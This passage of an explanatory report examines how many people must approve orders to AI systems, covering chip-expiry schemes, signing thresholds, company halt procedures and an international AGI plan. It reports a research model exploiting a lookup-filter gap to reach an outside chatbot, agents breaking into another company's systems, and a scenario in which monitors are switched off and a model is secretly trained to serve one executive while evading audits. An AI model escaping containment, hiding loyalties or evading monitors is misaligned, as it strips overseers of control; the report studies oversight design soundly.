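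Letting a single approver extend the rules removes that threat but creates another. All the approvers might agree on stricter rules after discovering a new risk, and one of them might then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Approvers needed for a secret extension | Approvers needed to force a lockdown |
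|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three approvers, even a simple majority lets two of them coerce the third by threatening to lock down its chips. Carrying out the threat would lock down their own chips too, unless they had a way around the controls, so it works best for states that depend less on AI than their target does. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, either kind of abuse would take five states, but nine states would find it harder to agree on changes.

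Aarne and Petrie offer two technical remedies. Chips could prove to inspectors which version of the rules they were running and block any return to an older one. This would catch a secret extension in any data centre that inspectors knew about, but a state could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit and move them to a hidden site. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could sit inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions. This would directly address the problem of keyholders signing contradictory orders, but Aarne and Petrie leave its design to further research.

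They also consider accepting the hostage problem. Some people might want any approver to be able to halt AI development because the whole world bears the risk, and a weaker state could use that power to bargain for a share of the benefits or for more safety. This is easier to defend if the veto covers only the chips that developers use for research. Chips that run existing models in critical services would keep working, under rules against using them for research.

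#### A fallback instead of a lockdown

A chip whose rules had expired could revert to a permanent, more restrictive set of rules instead of locking down. Small clusters with slow connections might still be allowed to run any computation, and models the authorities had confirmed as safe might stay usable forever. Aarne and Petrie compare these baseline rules to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take them away.

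A fallback makes deadlock less dangerous and hostage-taking less rewarding. If it covered most ordinary uses, the agreement might not need extensions, and states might be more willing to accept a k-of-n vote because a state that disliked the new rules could stay on the fallback. But the fallback would shut major states out of frontier research indefinitely, which they would probably not accept. The fallback would also be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

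Another way to limit later abuse is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Designers could get this effect by leaving out expiry, because owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom. The approvers could not tighten the rules later, so they would have to start with very strict ones. They also could not force anyone to repair a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie imagine a ratchet being used after a serious accident, when states might ban all large computations and then permit them one type at a time.

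#### When deadlock makes leaving attractive

States can also leave an agreement that no longer works for them. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs and set the value of continued cooperation at 1. A bloc that leaves wins the resulting race with probability p, and winning is worth W. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and both catastrophe and losing are worth 0. Staying is the better choice when

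W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If W is 1.5, d is 10% and the agreement works as intended, a bloc gains by leaving only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If repeated deadlock reduced the value of staying from 1 to 0.8, the break-even chance would drop to 59%. So a veto can protect a state from bad rules, but using it often can give the state's rivals a reason to leave.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance is enough to make leaving attractive even when the agreement works well. The model also treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes leaving more tempting than the formula implies.

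Binding rules have one serious disadvantage in this model. A state that breaks the controls on its own chips may race ahead while its rivals' chips are still restricted, and it can veto any change that would lift those restrictions. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported what they were doing instead of enforcing the rules, because a betrayed state could then respond at once. But the states would also have a great deal of unrestricted computing power, and they could start a very fast race if the agreement broke down.

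### Three signatures a week

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests a simpler rule with the opposite default: industrial AI chips should run only if they receive weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Any one of the three could stop the chips by withholding its signature. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, giving people time to prepare for much more capable AI.

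The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not authorise one chip without authorising them all. Buterin sees this as a safeguard against exemptions, especially for armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Shared signatures also make the selective attacks that worry Aarne and Petrie much harder. No coalition could use them to throttle one country's chips, and a country that pressed one of the bodies to withhold its signature would lose the use of its own chips too. But a country with few AI chips would lose little, and could still benefit from threatening to do this.

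Buterin argues that the scheme would do little harm to developers until someone used it, and that it would not intrude on private life. It would not apply to consumer hardware, and having to go online every week for a signature would be enough of a nuisance to discourage anyone from extending it to laptops. He also thinks a hardware limit would keep working as AI methods change, because quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology. He supports the idea only if legal liability proves too weak, and he calls it a temporary stopgap. He estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do now.

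Aarne and Petrie describe an operating licence with nearly the reverse effect. A chip would need a signed licence from at least one of several major states to keep working, so it would stop working only if all of those states refused to license it.

Some of these rules would accidentally stop the chips far more often than others. Suppose three bodies each sign once a week and independently miss 1% of their deadlines because of technical faults or disputes among staff.

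| Signatures needed each week | Bodies needed to stop the chips | Chance of an accidental stop within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3, as Buterin proposes | 1 | 79% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 1 of 3, as in Aarne and Petrie's licence | 3 | 0.005% |

Accidental stops in most years would make the scheme intolerable and soon put the bodies under pressure to sign automatically. The bodies could prevent most of these stops if each split its key among five officers and used a threshold signature that requires any three of them. If each officer independently misses 1% of deadlines, the annual chance of an accidental stop falls from 79% to about 0.15%. A body could still stop every chip by deliberately withholding its signature.

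The interval between signatures also limits how fast a refusal can work. Under Buterin's rule, the chips could run for up to a week after a body decided to stop them. Under a three-month rule, approvers who changed their minds the day after an extension would have to wait almost three months. Either rule might be fast enough to slow a dangerous trend, but stopping an AI system already breaking into other networks would take an explicit order that takes effect at once.

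Neither scheme was ready in 2026, when commercial protection still could not withstand a state with physical access to the chips. If a manufacturer began serious work in December 2026, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that chips with built-in checks would replace other chips in frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Buterin's rule requires less of the hardware, because the chip only has to check three signatures and keep accurate time. A flexHEG has to determine whether a computation breaks a rule, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip can always do so, since misuse often depends on what people do with the results. But both schemes fail if an owner can tamper with the clock or bypass the checking processor.

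### Ways around a deadlock

Designers can also keep a high threshold and add exceptions for times when too few keyholders are available. Emergency powers, deputies, time delays and key recovery all make paralysis less likely, but each also gives an attacker another way to get approval.

#### Emergency powers

An emergency rule usually lets fewer people act. If two keyholders can reduce a 4-of-5 quorum to 2-of-5 by declaring an emergency, two corrupt keyholders can do so at any time, so the real threshold is two. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of capture rises from 0.003% to 2.3%, an increase of about 750 times.

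Much of this danger disappears if emergency powers cover only actions that restrict the AI system. Two keyholders could be allowed to pause a model or cut off its network access, but not to copy its weights, remove safeguards or give it new orders. The pause should end after a fixed time unless the full quorum confirms it. Two keyholders could still pause the model needlessly, but that is usually easier to undo than the theft of its weights.

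ICANN can speed up its procedure without requiring fewer people. IANA must be able to hold a signing ceremony at 30 days' notice, but in a serious emergency it expects to hold one within about 48 to 72 hours. Officers must keep their travel documents valid for this purpose. The policy also requires a written procedure for ceremonies where too few officers are available.

Officers can also sign ahead of time. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days and normally has to expire within 180 days. If there is reasonable doubt that later ceremonies can take place, the officers may sign for dates further ahead, and IANA stores those signatures securely until they are needed. Both companies that operate the signing system must consent to this, and their executives must approve it. IANA added the exception in April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel.

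Signing ahead suits a service that should almost never stop, but it is a poor fit for Buterin's scheme. If the three bodies signed six months of weekly permissions in advance, the chips would keep running through a long disruption, but whoever held the stored signatures could also keep the chips running after the bodies had decided to shut them down.

#### Deputies

A keyholder who is ill or travelling can let a deputy sign. If keyholder and deputy are each unavailable 10% of the time, independently, a seat is empty 1% of the time, and the chance that a 3-of-5 quorum cannot form drops from 0.86% to 0.001%. But an attacker can capture the seat through either person. If both can sign at any time and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that a seat is compromised rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the chance of capturing the quorum rises about sevenfold, to 0.8%.

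Letting a deputy sign only during a member's recorded absence reduces this risk. The deputy should also hold no seat and represent nobody else. If two members of a 3-of-5 quorum ask a third member to sign for them, that member controls three approvals and can act alone. The deputy's permission also has to expire automatically, so that nobody can exploit a forgotten one as the Ronin thieves did.

#### Time delays

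A rule can treat silence as consent after a delay. For example, an order might normally need three of five approvals, but take effect after 14 days with only two unless at least two keyholders object. If each keyholder's 10% chance of being unavailable is entirely due to absence, this lowers the chance of paralysis from 0.86% to 0.05%, because a good order fails only when at least four of the five are away.

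Capture rises only from 0.12% to about 0.18% if the available honest keyholders hear about the order and object. If an attacker can keep the notice from reaching them, two corrupt approvals are always enough, and capture rises to 2.3%. The rule therefore needs a notice that nobody can suppress and a waiting period long enough to cover holidays. It should also apply only to orders that can safely wait. Copying model weights is irreversible even after a delay, so keyholders' silence on such an order should still count as refusal.

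A delay after full approval makes capture harder because it gives outsiders time to expose a bribe or a false briefing, but it also slows down every good order.

#### Replacing a lost key

IACR could rerun its election because the members still knew how they wanted to vote. A company that lost the only key to a set of encrypted weights would have to train the model again. A way to recover or replace keys is therefore worth having, but anyone who can issue a new key can also take over a keyholder's seat.

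A recovery group should be at least as hard to capture as the group that signs. ICANN requires three of seven officers for signing, and five of seven different people for recovery, who would also need an encrypted backup. If each person has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of capturing five of the seven is 0.0006%. If two shares were enough, it would be 4.4%, and an attacker would ignore the officers and go after the recovery shares. But with the higher threshold, losing three shares makes recovery impossible, which is why the yearly checks matter.

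Recovery is harder when every keyholder has a veto. If one state in the basic flexHEG scheme permanently lost its signing key, the approvers could no longer change the rules, even to install a replacement key, though a majority could still extend the existing ones. The agreement could let the other states replace a lost key without the owner's signature, but they might then declare a troublesome state's key lost and give its seat to someone else. It would be safer for each state to split its key among several of its own institutions and test the shares every year, so that a loss is unlikely and no other state needs the power to replace the key.

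## Who must approve what inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more about the tests a model must pass than about how many people must agree before anyone directs it. Their clearest multi-party rules cover access to the model weights. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on most other steps, with input from advisers and oversight from a board committee.

### Access to the weights

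Anthropic introduced two-party control for access to model weights in May 2025, as one of more than 100 new security controls. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights identifies themselves with a physical security key, gives a justification, and gets a second person to authorise the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

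The rule guards against theft by certain people. Anthropic designed its controls to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope. It defines a basic insider as someone with no access to the systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access or can request temporary access. Everyone entitled to make a request under two-party control is therefore a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic does not claim its security standard will stop them. Requiring a second approver still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not promise that this would be enough. It said in its announcement that it would keep improving its defences against such insiders, and the longer report lists reducing exceptions and bypasses among the work still to do.

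The protection from requiring a second person depends heavily on who may fill that role, which Anthropic's report does not specify. Suppose 20 employees are eligible, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to approve anything the chief executive requests. A bad request then succeeds 10% of the time if software picks the approver at random. If the chief executive can choose, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 is willing, and he may well know which one.

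Two-party control also does not govern what the model is told to do, because it requires no further signature once an engineer has access.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also lists multi-party approval among the company's protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logging. It does not give the number of approvers.

### Training, staff use and release

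OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles a model from training to deployment. A model goes through three stages (research, use by staff, and release) and must pass a safety review before moving to the next one, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

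During research, the model runs in a sealed environment without internet access. Moving it to staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easily monitors can follow its actions. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would behave. Release involves more tests, including some by outside parties for the most capable models.

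Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The leadership can reject even a unanimous recommendation for stronger safeguards, so the advisory group has no veto. In the November arrangement, the group may check the decision at each stage but does not have to.

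OpenAI has committed to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement would no longer hold. An executive who overrode the advisers would therefore have to write down a reason or leave an obvious gap in the record.

The rules for training runs are newer and less settled. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI described the evidence it wanted but did not say who would decide that there was enough.

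The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence like those used in aviation, as a goal. Keyholders could evaluate such documentation when deciding whether to approve a run, but a requirement to produce it would not appoint any keyholders.

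### The specification, the safeguards and the orders

OpenAI has a procedure for changing its governance framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, executive leadership and several other officers may propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days. The framework contains no such procedure for changing the model specification, although a change there could alter whose orders a model puts first.

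Anthropic's report says that customer organisations can receive exemptions from certain safety filters, under continued monitoring, if they pass checks on their legitimacy, security and past conduct. The report does not specify how many employees must approve an exemption, or extend the procedure to staff who want an unfiltered model for themselves.

OpenAI's main published check on orders to a running model is an automatic reviewer. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI expects employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on this reviewer, which picks out risky operations and refers them back to the user. This can catch the agent's mistakes, but it helps less against an employee who gave a harmful order on purpose, because the decision goes back to that same employee.

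### Who can order a halt

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company has built a central system for its research clusters that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a stopped job goes on a list, which the software running the model checks before refusing the job's next request for output. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because this software briefly stores recent permissions. If the central system breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from frontier research jobs until the system is restored.

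Depending on the risk, the monitoring system, which is made of AI models, can either raise an alarm or pause a job without a human order. The most detailed rule on when people should pause a job is the one OpenAI published in August. When a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

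This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so doubt leads to a stop. But it doesn't specify whether one team may pause a run over the objections of the other two, or whether an executive may overrule all three. If each team independently has a 10% chance of failing to back a necessary stop, the company misses the stop 0.1% of the time when any team can act alone, and 27% of the time when all three must agree.

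An incident on 20 September 2026 tested these arrangements before OpenAI had announced Control Room. A research model found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to query an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the August rule called for a pause within half an hour.

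OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. Control Room should make a failed shutdown much less likely, because it cuts off the model's output centrally instead of relying on each researcher's program to carry out the shutdown. It can't shorten the time people take to decide, which can be up to 30 minutes, about 50 times as long as the halt itself now takes.

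### Boards and trusts

In September 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI was turning its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board with authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chaired the committee, which had four members at the time.

A power to delay a launch protects less than a requirement to approve it, because the launch goes ahead by default if the committee does not meet or hears about a problem too late. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how firmly the committee uses its power, since a company need not announce that it delayed a release.

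Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and gain, in stages, the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The directors they have elected include Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. The design gave the trustees no vote on individual releases, so they influence those only through the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

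A board may be unable to replace a leader even when it has the legal right to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The staff decided the outcome because the company could not operate without them. If AI systems did most of the staff's work, threatening to leave would give employees less power to get a dismissed leader reinstated, but also less power to restrain a leader who controlled the systems.

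### A chief executive who asks for access

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks current arrangements could let one person take control of the world. Its *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems already do most of its research in July 2027. The chief executive fears the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that refuses no requests and keeps no logs, and he asks it how to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him.

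The main obstacle is the company's own monitoring. He has been collecting administrative permissions for a month, and he gets the rest by telling a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a confidential investigation into spies. With some monitors off, copies of his private model retrain the company's systems on doctored examples. The next model appears to follow the specification while working for him.

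Soon afterwards, the president creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, which decides by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. This quorum comes too late, because the model it directs is already loyal to one of its members. The model talks the other members out of seizing more power and passes its loyalty on to its successor. It also helps persuade the government to merge all American projects into one. Rival companies audit the successor with weaker AI systems but find no sign of the loyalty.

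AI Futures Project staff put the probability of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI systems do not themselves take over. These estimates are guesses, and the scenario requires several conditions to hold at once. Developers must be able to give a model the goals they want, and nobody else can be able to detect those goals. The staff acknowledge that these two assumptions are in tension. One company must also be far ahead of the others, and its chief executive must want to rule. But the chief executive would need only existing technology and a few compliant employees to defeat the company's security.

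Ordinary two-party control would have changed little in the story, because the employees would have signed off. According to a footnote, a more mature company would also bind its chief executive by limiting his access to what his job requires, dividing duties among several people and requiring multi-party authorization. The approvers would then need protection from being fired by the chief executive if they refused him. The scenario goes further, recommending tamper-proof oversight of everyone at such a company by the time models can hide their goals. It also recommends that no model be exempt from the specification, including models for internal use.

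A chief executive might not need secret training to make a model favour him. Model specifications are long, and vague about what a model should do when their rules conflict. He could rewrite the internal version so that the model resolves such conflicts in his favour, and publish only a summary.

The group does not think a small committee solves the problem. One of the two endings of its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, leaves control of AI with an oversight committee that includes the chief executive among several members. The group calls the extreme concentration of power in that committee a less than desirable part of the ending. It also thinks a takeover is more likely when small groups are counted as well as individuals.

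### A name on the decision

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) that the weakness is instead gradual delegation, in which people give control away one step at a time until nobody in the organisation is in a position to refuse. Draft rules that Microsoft published in September forbid its models to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for a machine, but it does not settle who has the power to shut the model down or who is accountable for failing to use that power.

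They want every developer to state publicly who in the company can stop a system, and they set four requirements for an acceptable answer. OpenAI's halt procedure meets most of them.

| Requirement | OpenAI's halt procedure |
|---|---|
| A named person who owns the decision | Three teams, with no person named |
| A date | Published in August 2026, with Control Room following in November |
| A number that others could measure | 30 minutes to decide, 35 seconds to halt |
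| A stop that people have used or tested | Used on 20 September, by hand after the automatic shutdown failed |

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for decisions, not a committee or a job title. In a committee, each member can say that the others agreed. They also want each consequential decision to be challenged before it takes effect, by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the answer. A quorum can meet both demands if one named executive proposes an order and answers for it, and several independent keyholders must still sign. A supervisor would see the whole record. The public would learn who decided and whether anyone had objected, but not the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

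Their models for refusal come from outside AI. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll every station, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. The launch rule requires unanimity, which is tolerable when a delay lasts a day but harder to accept when a rival company keeps working in the meantime.

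The companies' most serious objection is that requiring approvals would slow them down. OpenAI says that its stricter security added great cost and delay to its research, and it estimates that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. People also could not approve every step. OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on a single mathematical problem, and a training run involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at one by one. But that argument does not apply to rarer steps, such as starting the run or moving the model to the next stage. The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind those that continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore begin by asking only for publication, which slows nobody down.

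Adding approvers can also add signatures without adding scrutiny. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, since the number of stops alone is a poor measure of scrutiny. A committee that never refuses anything may not be checking proposals, or may be receiving only good ones. A company could find out by including test requests with serious faults. If an approver reads only half of what they sign, but notices the fault in every test request they read, there is a 99.9% chance that they would approve at least one of ten. Approvers can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing anything that might later look bad, as a surgeon might protect his record by turning away the sickest patients. For that reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, whatever its outcome.

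Approvers also need to understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, after agents had broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Any of those engineers might have had the power to stop the agents in May but seen no reason to use it. Outside evaluators could help. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving them permanent, employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This access would let them see more and warn earlier, but it would not give them the power to stop anything.

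### A board with legal force

A government could require outside approval. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would be needed if the United States brought the development of human-level AI into a single project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she makes proposals that include a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject the main decisions, especially training new models and expanding a system's permissions.

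Unlike with OpenAI's committee, the project would need the board's consent before acting. The board would also limit how much authority AI systems could have in automated research. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. The leadership or technical staff could call an emergency pause without meeting the strict requirements for going ahead.

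Hastings-Woodhouse gives as much attention to what the board would know. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs. The reports would go to the board, internal auditors, a separate risk team and the executive branch. A researcher who disagreed could have a representative argue the case without naming them.

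For urgent warnings she looks to CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. Copying that design would let one office keep a warning from the entire board, so an AI project would do better to let reports reach each member directly.

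An act of Congress would make the board harder to abolish than a company committee, but its independence would still depend on who could appoint and dismiss its members.

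## A shared international project with divided votes and weights

If several governments share an AI project, none of them can dismiss another's representatives. The most detailed plan for such a project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a coalition of democracies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He bases the plan on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s.

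MacAskill published the plan in January 2026 as work in progress, from a line of research he did not expect to continue. He is sure that many of the details are wrong, and offers them to give others something concrete to criticise. He adds in the notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that he has become more hesitant about having such a project at all. He now thinks it more likely that AI-driven improvements in AI software will have fairly muted effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe. A plain-English draft treaty in an appendix differs from the main text in ways that change who holds power.

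### Nine founders and their votes

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy a stake.

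Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10²⁷ calculations would need the project's approval, and inspectors would verify that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more AI companies and fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The aim is to build a large enough lead that the project can slow down at dangerous moments.

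The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages. Voting shares would match equity shares, except that companies would get no votes.

A simple majority settles most questions. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include which company builds the AI, the fundamental parts of the model specification, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that these rules are meant to give the allies real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

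If all the equity carries votes, the United States decides ordinary matters alone, and no major decision can pass without it because everyone else has only 48%. The United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than a major decision requires. If the eight hold equal stakes of about 1.9%, losing any one of them leaves the coalition short unless a later member makes up the difference. Any four founders can also block a major decision, however small their stakes, because only five would be left to support it. The four chip-making countries could do this as a bloc, and so could the United States' four Five Eyes partners.

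But companies cannot vote, and the last 23% will still be unsold when the project begins. The American share of the vote therefore depends on how the treaty counts votes.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No, it needs another 14.7 points |
| The founders' and the 10% for countries in good standing | 67.5% | Yes |
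| The founders' only | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States reaches two-thirds of the vote by itself whenever at least 22% of the equity carries no vote. Under the rule in the main text, it would still need five other founders to agree. But the draft treaty's voting clause omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Taken literally, the clause could let the United States make every major decision alone from the first day, including amending the treaty. If the treaty instead counted unsold equity as votes not cast in favour, and the reserved 10% carried no votes, only the founders' 67% would be available at the start, so every founder with more than a third of a percent would have a veto.

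Even with all the equity voting and the founders' condition restored, the plan protects the seven acts of directing an AI system very unevenly.

| Act | Rule in the plan | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the fundamentals of the model specification | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | No | No |
| Starting a large training run | Simple majority | Yes | No |
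| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | No | Yes |
| Removing safeguards | Simple majority, unless an agreed safety policy covers it | Yes | No |
| Giving consequential orders | Simple majority | Yes | No |
| Deploying | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | No | No |
| Stopping | A switch open to every founder | Yes | Yes |

The largest gap in the draft treaty's list of major decisions is orders to a running model. The treaty does require a specification that keeps the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. If the model follows that specification, an American majority cannot order it to help with a coup. If the specification is vague about a particular order, the majority decides. The list also omits approval of outside training runs, so the United States could approve its own companies' runs while refusing everyone else's.

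### Keys that do not match the votes

Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself. MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards, mainly in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, by secret sharing or something similar, so that decryption would take six of the nine parts. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

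The draft treaty divides the data centres but does not include the encryption or the switches, which negotiators would have to add. It puts half the computing power on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". This wording is loose because it could also mean the United States.

The founders would also have to decide whether control of the decryption key should match the distribution of votes. The encryption is meant to stop the United States from defecting, but any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States. Even if Washington voted against releasing the weights, six of its partners could defect by decrypting them and running them in their own data centres.

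One remedy is to split the key into two halves and require both for decryption. The United States would hold one half, and the other eight founders would share the second so that any five could rebuild it. Decryption would then need the United States and five others, which matches the vote more closely but would fail more often. If each founder is independently unavailable 10% of the time, a plain 6-of-9 rule fails in 0.8% of cases and the split-key version in about 10%.

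If each founder independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, six of the nine would be compromised together less than once in 800,000 cases. The risks are not independent, because most of the other eight founders rely on the United States for their defence, and the United States needs only five of them to go along. A split key also gives little control over a model that is already running, unless the chips can withstand attack by a state, and American forces could surround half of the machines.

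### One state's power to stop everything

MacAskill does not specify whether one founder's switch would stop every data centre or how long a stop would last. If one switch could stop them all, each of the nine founders would have a veto over whether the project continues, and could use it in disputes over the ordinary matters that the United States is supposed to decide alone. New Zealand's switch would have the same effect as Germany's, even though New Zealand would hold only about 0.2% of the equity if the eight founders other than the United States divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies.

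As with expiring permissions for AI chips, a founder could threaten a shutdown to win concessions. The threat would be most credible from a founder that depended little on the project's models. Outsiders could also halt the project by deceiving or hacking whichever of the nine governments guarded the switch least well.

Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 5% chance of ordering a wrongful stop in a given year. If one founder's order is enough, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 37% a year. Requiring two founders cuts it to 7%, and requiring three cuts it to 0.8%. Three governments would probably agree to a stop in a real emergency, but they might not after an American seizure, because the second and third would have to defy their main ally within hours. This is a reason to let one state order a short halt that expires.

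The switches also depend on people keeping them connected. Technicians in an American data centre could disable the switches there before soldiers arrived, and destroying the chips would not erase a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to accept shared switches. He relays Lukas Finnveden's suggestion that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. No founder could then destroy all the chips, so much of the deterrent would be lost. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight allies together could destroy 22% of the computing power, leaving the United States with 78%. If it followed territory, each side would keep half. An AGI project that had lost half its chips might still be far ahead of anyone else.

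### What Intelsat and the Security Council suggest

Intelsat's first rules gave the United States an even larger share of the votes than the AGI plan does. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the US share, based on telephone traffic, began at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. The founding agreement of 1964, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required the governing committee to seek unanimity. Failing that, a majority of votes decided, but 14 kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, budgets and contracts, needed a total vote at least 12.5 points above the largest member's share.

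For the most urgent of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if 60 days passed without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. MacAskill's plan has no rule that lowers the voting threshold after a delay. Such a rule might suit the choice of a contractor, but not an irreversible step such as releasing the weights.

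The United Nations Security Council, which can bind every UN member on security matters, has a much stricter rule. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, calls the result "gridlock by default".

| Body | What an important decision needs | Who can block alone | Who else can block |
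|---|---|---|---|
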